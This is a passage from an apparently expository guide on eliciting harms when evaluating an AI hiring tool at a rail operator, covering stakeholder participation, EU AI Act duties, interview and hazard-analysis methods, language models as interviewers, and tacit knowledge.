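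Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation is not always better than none. A token exercise can reinforce existing power inequalities or take the place of a more meaningful one. If the rail operator held a single two-hour session with applicants and then advertised the tool as "designed with applicants", applicants would find it harder to press a later complaint that nobody had listened to them.

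Cost is a strong reason not to involve everybody in every decision, but a much weaker reason to leave out a particular group. One interviewee's team started with the people who were easiest to contact, and so left out the people the project was supposed to benefit. The rail operator already has contact details for its rejected applicants, and interviewing 20 of them would cost little compared with buying the tool. Because they may hope to apply again, they would probably say more to an outside interviewer who keeps their names from the operator.

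### Stand-ins, human and simulated

Many projects save money by asking somebody else to speak for the affected group. Delgado and colleagues describe teachers who played children, actors who played patients, and technology company employees who represented people of similar backgrounds. Such stand-ins may know a lot about the group, but its members differ from one another, and a stand-in may have other interests. A recruiter speaking for applicants, for example, might not mention that applicants resent how long recruiters take to reply.

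Other projects trained a model on stakeholders' choices and let it vote on their behalf. In a project on allocating resources, people who at first favoured resources near their own homes started to consider poverty and income as they compared more options. Many had different priorities by the end, so a model trained on their early answers would have misrepresented them.

Large language models make a stand-in much easier to create, since an evaluator can instruct one to answer as a rejected applicant. The most favourable evidence comes from simulations of particular individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model. The simulated people reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their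 own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but it required interviewing everyone first. The method could reduce the number of follow-up interviews with applicants, but would not help with applicants whom nobody has interviewed.

Simulating a group from a label alone is harder. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They argue that models learn from text that rarely identifies its author's background, so what outsiders write about a group gets mixed with what its members write. Training also favours likely answers, which reduces the variety within a group. Their experiments found both problems, and changing the prompts reduced but did not remove them. The models are now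 several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But an evaluator can check a simulation only against real members of the group, which is impossible if the group is absent from the evaluation.

A language model could still usefully suggest entries for the blank cells of the ethical matrix, as long as the evaluator marks them as guesses and checks them with real people. A false suggestion then wastes only a few minutes of an interview. Using the model's answers to declare a cell empty would be riskier, because nobody would check that cell again. Even an accurate simulation would not satisfy those who think applicants have a right to a say, since it gives applicants no influence.

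### What law and standards require

If the rail operator is in the EU, its tool will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact of most kinds of listed system on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they risk. It must also cover human oversight and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

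Article 27 requires deployers to consider affected people but not to consult them. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, suggests that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, but a recital creates no duty. The opinion piece on the OECD's site is therefore wrong, at least about this article, to say that the Act requires stakeholder involvement.

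The duty will not apply to this class of system until 2 December 2027, under an amending law of 8 July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A publicly owned railway's lawyers would need to determine whether it counts as a public authority.

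EU data protection law goes slightly further. When an organisation has to assess a risky use of personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The amended Article 27 lets the operator refer to that assessment instead of repeating it, so one set of interviews with applicants could serve both assessments.

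Two widely used standards are weaker as obligations:

- ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It guides organisations in considering effects on individuals, groups and society, but because it is guidance, it cannot compel them to consult anyone.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It does mention consulting affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which leaves the decision with the organisation.

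An operator could therefore satisfy Article 27 with an ethical matrix that its managers had filled in by themselves.

An outside assessor might also expect a team to consult the groups it lists as affected. In Kim and colleagues' prototype, an assessor interviews people in each of the six roles, collects documents, and grades both the process and the outcomes as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. One part of the scale covers how the system fits into existing work. A team is Lagging if it has not considered how people do the task today, and Basic if it has but lacks approval or buy-in for the changes. The two higher grades require that agreement. By analogy, a list of affected groups that managers drew up without speaking to any of them would deserve Basic at best.

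Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on the document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people, none from the impacted communities, which they name as a gap for future work. An agency employee who works with people in need of housing warned that those people might not understand the interview questions at all. A rejected rail applicant might also struggle with questions about validation or error rates, and may know only that the rejection arrived four minutes after the application.

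## Methods for drawing out harms, and how well they work

An applicant rejected within four minutes may be unable to answer a question about error rates, but can describe what the speed suggested and how the rejection affected them. Whether an evaluator hears this depends partly on how they ask. Researchers have compared methods of asking since the 1980s, mainly by how much information each one produces. Safety engineers instead use a system's design to work out what could go wrong before anyone complains.

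### Ways of asking

In a structured interview, the evaluator asks everyone the same prewritten questions. An open interview has no script and follows whatever the person brings up. Shen, Singhal and Breaux write in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) that structured interviews are more rigorous but leave less room for new ideas, while open ones may neglect important topics. A semi-structured interview combines a script with follow-up questions that depend on the answers.

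At the rail operator, an evaluator might ask a recruiter to describe the last time a ranking surprised them, ask what they did next, and then work through fixed topics such as time, blame and skill. The evaluator would end with a summary for the recruiter to correct. Shen and colleagues collected 28 common interviewing mistakes from 14 papers. Several of these, such as accepting unclear answers, using jargon, or asking people to propose solutions, could easily lead an evaluator to miss a harm. For example, asking "What happened when you had to explain a ranking?" is more likely to produce a concern than asking "Should the tool have an explain button?", which produces an opinion about a button.

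In laddering, the interviewer starts from something the person has already said and repeatedly asks why it matters. Suppose a recruiter wants to see why a tool ranked a candidate low. The interviewer asks why, and the recruiter replies that hiring managers demand an explanation. When asked why that matters, the recruiter says that if the person hired instead turns out badly, the managers will say the recruiter should have overridden the tool. The recruiter's underlying concern is being blamed. The interviewer can also go down the ladder by asking what the recruiter would notice if the harm occurred, which suggests indicators. The answers form a hierarchy, with details at the bottom and the things people care about at the top. Someone pressed for a fifth reason may invent one.

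In card sorting, the evaluator writes one item on each card, such as a decision that the tool influences. The participant sorts the cards into groups, names the groups, and then sorts the cards again by a different criterion. A recruiter might separate decisions that are easy to defend from those that are hard to defend, which would show the evaluator which decisions the recruiter most fears being blamed for. Participants can sort only the cards they are given, so the method is better at organising known material than at finding something new.

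In a workshop, participants typically write down concerns alone, read them out, group similar ones and discuss where they disagree. One person's story can remind another of something similar. But recruiters may not admit to skipping applications while their manager is in the room, so the operator would need separate sessions for recruiters and managers.

Written scenarios are useful when nobody has used the system yet. The evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences and asks what could go wrong and for whom.

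### What the comparisons measured

*Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) reviewed experiments on how well these methods work. From 564 publications, the review kept 26, which contained 30 empirical studies of 43 techniques. An earlier report on the review, *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006), concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not appear to matter.

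That last result is surprising, and the rail operator should not rely on it when choosing an interviewer. Davis and colleagues call all their findings preliminary because most of the studies had never been replicated. A handful of small experiments can also easily miss a real difference.

The reviewers would have preferred a meta-analysis, which pools numerical results from several experiments into one estimate. This requires at least two repetitions of the same experiment, along with the size, mean and variance of each group. Software engineering experiments rarely meet these conditions, according to Dieste, Lopez and Ramos's 2008 update of the review, *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*. Researchers change the task, setting or type of participant from one study to the next, and often leave out variances or even means.

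The reviewers therefore counted results that agreed. If two studies compared similar techniques on a similar outcome and found the same effect, the reviewers took this as a sign that the effect was real. They had to decide what counted as similar. For example, one study compared interviews with laddering, and a marketing research study compared "free elicitation" with "hierarchical dichotomization". The reviewers treated free elicitation as a kind of interview, and hierarchical dichotomization as laddering with only two branches at each step. They replaced the names of techniques with codes to keep their own preferences from affecting the count.

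Counting uses studies that a meta-analysis would have to discard, but it gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. It also cannot show how much better one method is than another.

The 2008 update added 13 studies from publications that the reviewers could not obtain earlier. These studies overturned the earlier finding that open interviews and laddering sessions take about the same time. Of the four relevant studies, two found no difference and two found a difference, though the update's discussion section still repeats the old finding. Laddering was harder to apply than an open interview, but it gathered fuller information than sorting. Two studies agreed on each of these results.

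The update compares methods on the quantity and completeness of the information they produce, the time taken, efficiency and difficulty. None of its findings concerns the discovery of harms. Several of the experiments came from research on capturing an expert's knowledge in software, or on finding out which product attributes matter to consumers. A recruiter who fears blame has much more reason to hold back than an expert explaining how to classify something, so the ranking of methods may not carry over. The update also leaves group techniques, including workshops, for later work. Interviews are a reasonable default for the rail operator, but the evidence for them comes from tasks other than finding harms.

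### Stories about biased systems

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) present people with short stories in which an AI system behaves in a biased way and ask what harms they expect. The answers go into an ethical matrix with a column for each type of bias.

The researchers used five types of bias:

- Representation bias: the training data leave out some groups.
- Measurement bias: the system relies on a poor proxy for what it is supposed to assess.
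- Algorithmic bias: the design of the model causes more errors for some groups, for instance because the model is too simple.
- Evaluation bias: the developers tested the system on an unrepresentative sample.
- Deployment bias: an organisation uses the system in a way its designers did not intend.

The researchers combined each bias with four stakeholders in hiring and four in medical diagnosis, which gave 40 versions. GPT-4 drafted the stories. In one, a company screens applicants for a sales job with a system trained on past employees, mostly men from elite universities who worked in urban branches. The system often rejects other applicants even when they have the right skills. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly in computer science and related fields, each read two stories and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and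 the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

A harm went into the matrix if at least half of the respondents chose it. If no harm reached that level, the researchers included the most common answer and any others close to it. For harm to job applicants, lost opportunity was the most common answer in four of the five hiring stories, with 44% to 72% of respondents choosing it. Answers about the developer varied more. In the deployment story, 56% expected developers to lose control over the system, while in the evaluation story, 47% expected extra work for them.

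These results are weaker evidence about discovering harms than they may seem. Participants ticked harms from a list instead of naming their own. The researchers also removed society-wide harms from the list because they are hard to trace to a particular design decision. The sales story states that the system rejects qualified people, so a reader who ticks "opportunity loss" is recognizing a harm the story described, not discovering one.

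The statistics are also fragile. Between 14 and 19 respondents judged each combination of stakeholder and bias in hiring. The researchers ran eight tests of whether the pattern of harms differed between biases, one for each stakeholder in each field. Only the test for groups of patients gave strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.001). None of the four hiring tests reached the usual 0.05 threshold, though three passed the looser 0.10 threshold the researchers used for exploration. A follow-up analysis linked biased training data to "technology-facilitated violence" against developers (p = 0.004), but only two of 17 respondents had chosen that harm, and the story contains no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some answers did not fit the stories and describe the results as perceptions.

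Recruiters do not appear in the hiring matrix. GPT-4's list of stakeholders had included hiring managers, remaining HR staff, unions and applicants' families, but the researchers cut it to four stakeholders to keep the survey manageable. A rail operator that copied the matrix would therefore miss recruiters, the people whose over-reliance worries it most.

The stories themselves could still be useful if the evaluator described what the system does without saying whom it hurts, and asked an open question before showing any list. A story for recruiters might read: "The tool ranks 400 applicants overnight. You have one morning to choose ten for interview." Asking recruiters what might happen next leaves room for an answer that nobody on the team has thought of.

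### Starting from the system

All of these methods depend on someone imagining the harm. Hazard analysis instead starts with the system and traces how it could cause a loss. One widely used version is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The failure of London's dispatch system is an example.

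The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad enough conditions. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. At the rail operator, managers set the selection criteria, the tool ranks applicants, and recruiters decide whom to shortlist. Recruiters receive the rankings and chatbot answers. Reports on how new controllers perform go to the training manager, and perhaps to no one else.

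The analyst then takes each decision in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts, which for the decision to shortlist an applicant work out as follows:

- Someone fails to take the action when it is needed. A recruiter leaves out an applicant who is excellent in a crisis.
- Someone takes the action when it is unsafe. A recruiter shortlists an applicant who cannot manage disruption.
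- Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order. A recruiter shortlists an applicant before the result of a skills test arrives.
- Someone stops too soon or continues too long. This applies only to actions that last for some time, so it doesn't fit shortlisting, but it would fit the supervision of a new controller.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why a sensible person might act this way. One complete pass, using the second prompt, looks like this:

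| Step | Question | Answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | What must not happen? | Passengers or track workers die or suffer injury |
| Hazard | What state could lead to it? | A controller who cannot manage disruption is on duty |
| Unsafe control action | Which decision could produce that state? | A recruiter shortlists a highly ranked applicant without evidence of skill in disruption |
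| Cause | Why would somebody decide that? | The recruiter assumes the rank covers this skill, and nobody reports back on how earlier recruits performed |

An unsafe action does not always end in a loss, since the later interview might still catch the problem. But the pass exposed a cause that recruiters would be unlikely to mention, because those who never hear how their past choices turned out may not realise they lack this information. The table also suggests a metric, the share of shortlisted applicants whose files contain no evidence that they can manage disruption.

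Hazard analysis can also miss harms. Someone has to choose which losses to analyze, and an analyst from a safety department may list injuries but forget that a qualified applicant could lose a fair chance at a job. The diagram's accuracy depends on the analyst's knowledge of how people work. London's managers, for example, would have left out of it the crews' custom of choosing their own vehicles. Analysts therefore need interviews to draw the diagram, and they can use the finished analysis to prepare questions for further interviews.

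### Few existing measures reach the harm

An evaluator with a list of harms might look for suitable metrics in the research literature. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) used ideas from system safety to examine 791 measures they collected from 257 papers on the ethics of AI systems. They linked each measure to a part of the system, a hazard and a harm.

In their scheme, a measure captures an *attribute*, which is an observable property of the system or one of its parts. A *criterion* is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values, and a value on the wrong side can signal a hazard. The hazard may then lead to a harm, which they define as something people experience. For the rail operator, the attribute could be the share of shortlisted applicants with evidence of skill in handling disruption. If the criterion is 100% and the evaluator finds such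 evidence for 46 of 50 applicants, the operator has a hazard, although nobody has yet come to harm.

Most of the measures stop well short of harm:

- 57% assess the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assess how people interact with the output. (Some measures fall into more than one group.)
- 27% come with an explicit criterion. The rest leave users to decide how bad a result has to be before they act on it.
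- In no case had researchers traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

About 90% of the measures in Rismani and colleagues' catalogue concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. They found no measures of technology-facilitated violence or of cultural, political or socio-economic harm to society. An evaluator who started with the catalogue and looked for concerns to match it would probably reproduce those gaps.

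The catalogue does include measures of over-reliance, such as the acceptance rate (how often people follow the system's suggestions) and how far a person's decision threshold moves when the system helps. Both measure how much the system influences people but, like the override rate, they don't show how many of the suggestions people followed were wrong.

The review's database search covered papers published up to August 2023, so it largely misses recent work on general-purpose models. Assigning measures to hazards and harms also took judgement, and the lead author did most of that coding. Even so, the lack of a link between measures and experienced harm is too consistent for different coding decisions to explain. The rail operator therefore has to establish for itself whether a measure predicts anything that recruiters, applicants or passengers would recognise as harm.

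### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take time, and a language model could conduct hundreds of them at once. Researchers have tested models in several parts of the job.

Language models can write good interview questions. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from real interviews and asked it for the next question. Raters found its questions about as clear, relevant and informative as the ones the human interviewers asked. In another experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid a particular interviewing mistake, and raters preferred the model's question in 68% of 128 pairs. However, a single analyst wrote all the human questions. The raters also only read the questions, so the experiment did not measure what interviewees would have said in response.

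Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o conduct whole interviews. In 33 sessions, students played the owner of a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts who wanted new software. The better of two versions, which had three sentences of instructions, fully drew out 61% of the requirements on a prepared list and partly drew out another 13%. It made about as many common interviewing mistakes as students with some training in interviewing.

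Scores were much lower on a harder test, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, interviewed a simulated user about 101 websites. The user began with an incomplete request and revealed a missing requirement only if the model asked about it. The best model drew out 32% of these unstated requirements, and the models found almost none about visual style. Their useful questions often came late in the conversation. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) likewise says that free-form chat with a model is poor at uncovering implicit requirements systematically and tends to produce generic questions early on.

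The 74% and 32% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Korn and colleagues counted every requirement in a briefing that the students had just read, including those the students volunteered, and gave credit for partial answers. Jin and colleagues counted only what the user had left out, and their simulated user never volunteered anything. Their test is closer to the task of an evaluator looking for harms, though requirements for a website are very different from fears about a hiring tool. Newer models may also score higher than the seven they tested.

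Models can also assist a human interviewer. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared 21 interviews by untrained people who had AI help with 22 by people with training but no AI help. The AI wrote the script, tracked which topics the conversation had covered and suggested follow-up questions on request.

| Average per interview | AI help, no training | Training, no AI help |
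|---|---|---|
| Script quality, out of 100 | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Interviewer turns | 54.5 | 32.1 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |

The interviewers with AI help went deeper into fewer topics. This could be a disadvantage when looking for harms, because eight good questions about time savings will not reveal a concern about disability. The study cannot show whether the AI or the lack of training caused the difference, since the two groups differed in both. The scripts probably contributed, because the AI grouped a similar number of questions under half as many topics. An evaluator could correct for this by asking for a script with one topic for each row of the ethical matrix.

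After the interview, a model can search the transcript for needs that nobody stated outright. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner et al., 2026), experts saw useful potential for automation or saving time in 75% of the needs the system inferred. This is not evidence that the stakeholders had those needs. If a model infers from a transcript that recruiters fear blame, the evaluator should ask the recruiters whether they do.

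In the largest exercise, in December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its model Claude to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people took part in seven days. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, they came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The company had earlier tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. These numbers show that AI interviews can reach many people, but not whether a human interviewer would have heard different fears. All the participants had chosen to use an AI system, unlike the rail operator's applicants.

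Korn and colleagues suggest using a model to interview many stakeholders in a first round and keeping human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases. The rail operator could invite all its rejected applicants to a short automated interview, then have a person speak to some of those who raise serious concerns. That person could also speak to some who declined the invitation, since applicants who believe that software rejected them unfairly may not want to discuss it with software.

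### When to stop

Korn and colleagues noticed that their interviewer quickly wrapped up when people said they were short of time or interest, sometimes without giving a summary or asking who else to consult. This was polite but may have lost information. Human interviewers also have to decide when they have heard enough. Mitzi Pitts and Glenn Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, examined the rules of thumb that analysts use:

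- Mental list: stop when every item on a list in the analyst's head has an answer.
- Representational stability: stop when the analyst's picture of the problem no longer changes.
- Difference threshold: stop when the latest information adds little to what the analyst already knows.
- Magnitude threshold: stop when the total amount of information seems sufficient.

Each rule can mislead an evaluator looking for harms. A list contains only the harms the evaluator thought of beforehand. When new interviews stop changing the picture, the evaluator may have understood the problem, or the last five interviewees may all do the same job. Even a large set of transcripts may come entirely from recruiters.

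The difference threshold is probably the most natural rule for an evaluator, who might stop after several interviews produce no new concern. If a share *p* of a group has a concern, the chance that none of *n* people picked at random from the group has it is approximately (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 10% of rejected applicants have a concern that nobody has mentioned yet. The chance that the next four interviews also miss it is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so four interviews without a new concern are poor grounds for stopping. Twenty interviews would all miss it 12% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the chance below 5%.

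This assumes that everyone who has the concern mentions it. If only half do, the chance that 20 interviews miss it rises from 12% to 36%. More interviews will then help less than better questions or a different method.

The calculation also applies to each group separately. An evaluator can interview thirty recruiters and learn nothing about how often disabled applicants abandon the form, so the rail operator needs a stopping point for every row of its matrix. It can reasonably stop sooner where the worst outcome is an hour of wasted work than where it is a fatal accident. Before closing the list, the evaluator should compare it with the hazard analysis. If the analysis contains a cause that no interviewee raised, such as the missing reports on earlier recruits, it is worth talking to the recruiters at least once more.

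## What stakeholders know but do not say

Talking to recruiters again will help only if they mention what matters. People leave out much of what they know, sometimes without realising that they know it. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in Austria and Brazil in which practitioners named incomplete or hidden requirements more often than any other problem. Requirements engineers use the term *tacit knowledge* for anything a stakeholder knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used it more narrowly, for expertise that people cannot put into words.

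### Who knows what

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues later added the fourth combination, the unknown known. *Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) uses the four classes to review techniques for finding requirements. The definitions below follow *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi).

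| Class | Meaning | In the rail example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The stakeholder has passed the information on and the evaluator has understood it | A recruiter explains that she has one morning to draw up each shortlist |
| Known unknown | The evaluator knows or suspects that the stakeholder has the information, but has not heard it yet | Recruiters must have some way of deciding when to override a ranking |
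| Unknown known | The stakeholder has the information and the evaluator does not suspect that it exists | Recruiters phone a colleague in the applicant's region before they override |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them has the information | Nobody in the room knows whether a safety regulator restricts how the operator selects controllers |

An evaluator can resolve a known unknown by asking about it, but there is no obvious question to ask about an unknown known. Finding an unknown unknown usually requires another person or a document. In one of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, a customer and an analyst discussed a smart lift's functions and safety at length, but neither raised certification.

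Sutcliffe and Sawyer think open-ended interview questions can bring out unknown knowns. They see limited potential in workshops and prototypes, and consider discovery through observation largely a matter of luck. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

### Where a concern gets lost

Gervasi and colleagues also describe what has to happen to a piece of information before it is of any use to the person asking. Their account has four conditions, and the hiring tool could fail each of them:

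- **Expressible:** the stakeholder can put it into words. An experienced controller can tell from an application who would cope with disruption, but cannot explain how.
- **Articulated:** the stakeholder does put it into words. A recruiter could admit to accepting rankings unread on busy mornings, but keeps quiet for fear of blame.
- **Accessible:** the evaluator understands it and can use it. A recruiter says she "checks" the top ten applicants. The evaluator assumes she reads their applications, when she only confirms that they live close enough to the control centre.
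- **Relevant:** it matters to the evaluation. A recruiter spends half the interview on the chatbot's typeface, and the evaluator learns nothing about harm.

People can also leave out relevant facts because they think they are irrelevant. An art historian in Ferrari and colleagues' study wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. Many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, but he did not mention this until the analyst asked which image format they were in.

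*Unknown knowns*, a summary of a panel discussion on the subject, lists four reasons people do not share what they know. They may withhold it deliberately for some advantage, not realise that it is valuable, try and fail to express it, or be unaware that they know it. *Essays on Information Elicitation for Decision Making in Systems Engineering* (2016), a doctoral thesis, adds that some people are not committed to the project, which could easily be true of a rejected applicant.

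How an evaluator can learn what stakeholders leave unsaid depends on why they leave it unsaid. A recruiter who fears blame needs a promise of confidentiality that she believes, and better questions are no substitute for it. A controller who cannot explain his judgement may do better sorting real applications while the evaluator asks about each choice.

### Unstated rules and unmentioned topics

Some of what people leave out consists of rules of thumb. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012), in *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, describe these using default logic, a formal notation for conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. A recruiter's rule might be:

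LongService(x) : M Calm(x) / Calm(x)

A recruiter might assume that an applicant with long service is calm under pressure, unless she knows something to the contrary. The evaluator hears only the conclusion, "she'd be calm", and may build a metric on it without learning that the recruiter inferred it from length of service.

Such rules have limits that people rarely state. Burnay and colleagues gave 260 students a story in which forms of transport with their own infrastructure were usually reliable, but trains had recently become unreliable. The students had to decide whether they could still trust boats. The researchers varied the story along six dimensions, one at a time, including place and time, the rules in force and the purpose of the transport, and each affected the answers. When the story was set in present-day Belgium, 44% of students still applied the general rule to boats, but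 only 7% did when it was set in 2025, then more than a decade away. Part of that drop came from students who said they could not tell. The story was also artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about recruiters. But the experiment suggests a useful follow-up question, which is when the rule would stop working. A recruiter might trust long service in a busy region but not in one where little goes wrong.

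Stakeholders also leave out whole topics. In *What stakeholders will or will not say*, Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014) set out to map the topics that come up in interviews and show how likely stakeholders are to raise each one without prompting. They drew up the topics with requirements professionals and then surveyed business people. An interviewer can use the map to prepare questions on topics that people tend not to volunteer.

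Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) describe a survey in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* and call its results inconclusive. People tended to volunteer information on some groups of topics and not on others, and more experienced people volunteered more. However, the survey asked people to predict whether they would mention a topic, and they can hardly predict this for knowledge they do not realise they have.

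The rail operator would do better to make its own map. In the first few interviews, the evaluator could mark which cells of the ethical matrix each person brings up unprompted, then ask about the rest. Suppose none of 12 recruiters mentions disabled applicants, but seven describe a problem when asked. Without those follow-up questions, the evaluator would have left those cells blank.

### Admitting a misunderstanding

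Confusion in an interview can also lead to tacit knowledge, provided the interviewer owns up to it. Ferrari and colleagues simulated 34 interviews with 18 "customers", who described software they would like someone to build. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, art history and property valuation, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari conducted every interview himself. From his notes and the recordings, the researchers collected 232 fragments of speech that he had found ambiguous, and used them to develop four categories:

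- **Unclarity:** the analyst can't make sense of a statement, or can't reconcile it with what he already believes.
- **Multiple understanding:** he sees several plausible meanings. One customer wanted a dashboard for "specific areas", which could have been places or policy topics.
- **Incorrect disambiguation:** he settles on one meaning and it is wrong. He may notice this at once, later or never.
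- **Correct disambiguation:** he settles on the right meaning although another was possible. Ferrari and colleagues include this for completeness and never observed it, because a conversation carries on normally when it happens.

Analysts can learn more by admitting that they are confused. One customer wanted to know when his bus would arrive and also to see where it was. The analyst asked why, since the waiting time seemed to be enough. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because if it was stuck, he would travel another way. He had not mentioned this before, although it was one of the main purposes of the software.

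People leave out what seems obvious to them. When a listener gets confused, the speaker is often relying on something the listener doesn't know, and admitting the confusion gives the speaker a reason to explain it. If the analyst had nodded and written down "show position of bus", he would have recorded the request correctly but missed its purpose.

Ferrari and colleagues classified nearly all the ambiguous fragments as revealing either tacit knowledge or something that neither side had been aware of. The exceptions were 9% of the fragments from software engineers and 4% of those from the other experts. The researchers say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study, and they advise readers not to draw general conclusions from the counts. They developed the categories from the same fragments they counted, and they decided for themselves what each fragment had revealed. They also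 had no comparison interviews in which the analyst let his confusion pass, so they cannot tell how much would have come out anyway.

The method fails when a wrong interpretation makes sense. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said her daughter liked movement that changed. The analyst took this to mean a change of speed. Only her later description of a sequence of movements, "three in this direction, two in this direction", showed him that she meant a change of direction.

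An evaluator therefore needs to check some answers that seem clear. For example, the evaluator could pick yesterday's third-ranked applicant and ask the recruiter who "checks" the top ten what she opened and what she looked for.

### What the interviewer already knows

Whether an answer seems odd depends on what the interviewer knows about the work. *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) examines this using interviews, questionnaires and written reports from university students, some of whom knew the field they were asking about. Prior knowledge affected how the interviewers communicated with customers and understood their needs. Participants saw both benefits and drawbacks to having it, and the interviews themselves also went differently.

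Earlier research that Hadar and colleagues review suggests that an interviewer who shares the stakeholder's vocabulary can ask more specific questions and recognise needs that an expert finds too obvious to mention. But it also suggests that experts tend to overestimate how well they have understood a text in their own field. In one field study, both users and developers complained that developers made assumptions about requirements when they should have asked. The requirements researcher Daniel Berry recommends that a team include at least one expert and one "smart ignoramus", an intelligent person who knows nothing about the field and so asks about everything. Hadar and colleagues also see advantages in mixed teams.

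For the rail operator, a former controller could make a good interviewer. She would know that when a recruiter asks for experience of "degraded working", he means running trains when equipment has failed. But she might assume that every region handles it as hers did, and a colleague from outside the railway would be more likely to ask about this.

Even mistaken knowledge can be useful. The analyst in Ferrari and colleagues' study believed that nobody was fined for recycling incorrectly. When a customer's remark about fines did not fit this belief, he asked about it instead of assuming the customer was wrong, and learned that the customer's town did fine residents.

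Interviewers also fail to pass on what they have learned. Aranda and colleagues analysed studies in which 134 people, mostly students, gathered information about a messaging system or a battery-recycling plant. Most interviewed someone for half an hour and then wrote a report. On average, the reports covered well under half of the concepts, processes and requirements. Participants usually picked up the central ones and those closely connected to them, but missed those with more distant connections. Experience made no apparent difference, though few participants had more than ten years.

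To find out whether the interview was the cause, the researchers had 24 participants listen to a recording that described everything. They then wrote a report and, after that, answered a questionnaire.

| Share of elements identified after the recording | In the report | In the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 35% | 71% |
| Battery recycling | 56% | 67% |

The participants had apparently taken in much more than they wrote down. The groups were small, and questions can jog a person's memory, so the gap probably overstates what they could have written unaided. In any case, the remedy takes little effort. After each interview at the rail operator, a colleague could take the interviewer through the ethical matrix cell by cell and write down the answers. Otherwise, some of what the interviewer learned may never reach the evaluation team's records.

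### Watching the work

In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which developers had made a serious effort to consult users. DNV, which inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 surveyors. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, tested the software with them every two or three months and could contact them with questions. The researchers conducted nine interviews and observed surveyors for more than 80 hours, sometimes following them through storage tanks and up crane towers.

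They found several things that had not reached the developers:

- Surveyors decided where to look partly by "gut feeling". One went straight to the explosion-proof lights within minutes of boarding and then found numerous faults. He said he could not describe this skill to developers.
- They spent much of their time building good relations with the captain and crew, who could open hatches or pause maintenance for them. They often did this while looking at drawings and checklists together, so the software had a social use that nobody had designed it for. Surveyors considered this part of the job informal and irrelevant to developers.
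- They were supposed to record faults in the application during short breaks on deck. It took too many taps, so they took photographs or made notes on paper.

In interviews, surveyors simplified their descriptions of their work and left out the interruptions. On board, they could point to what was happening and explain it in detail.

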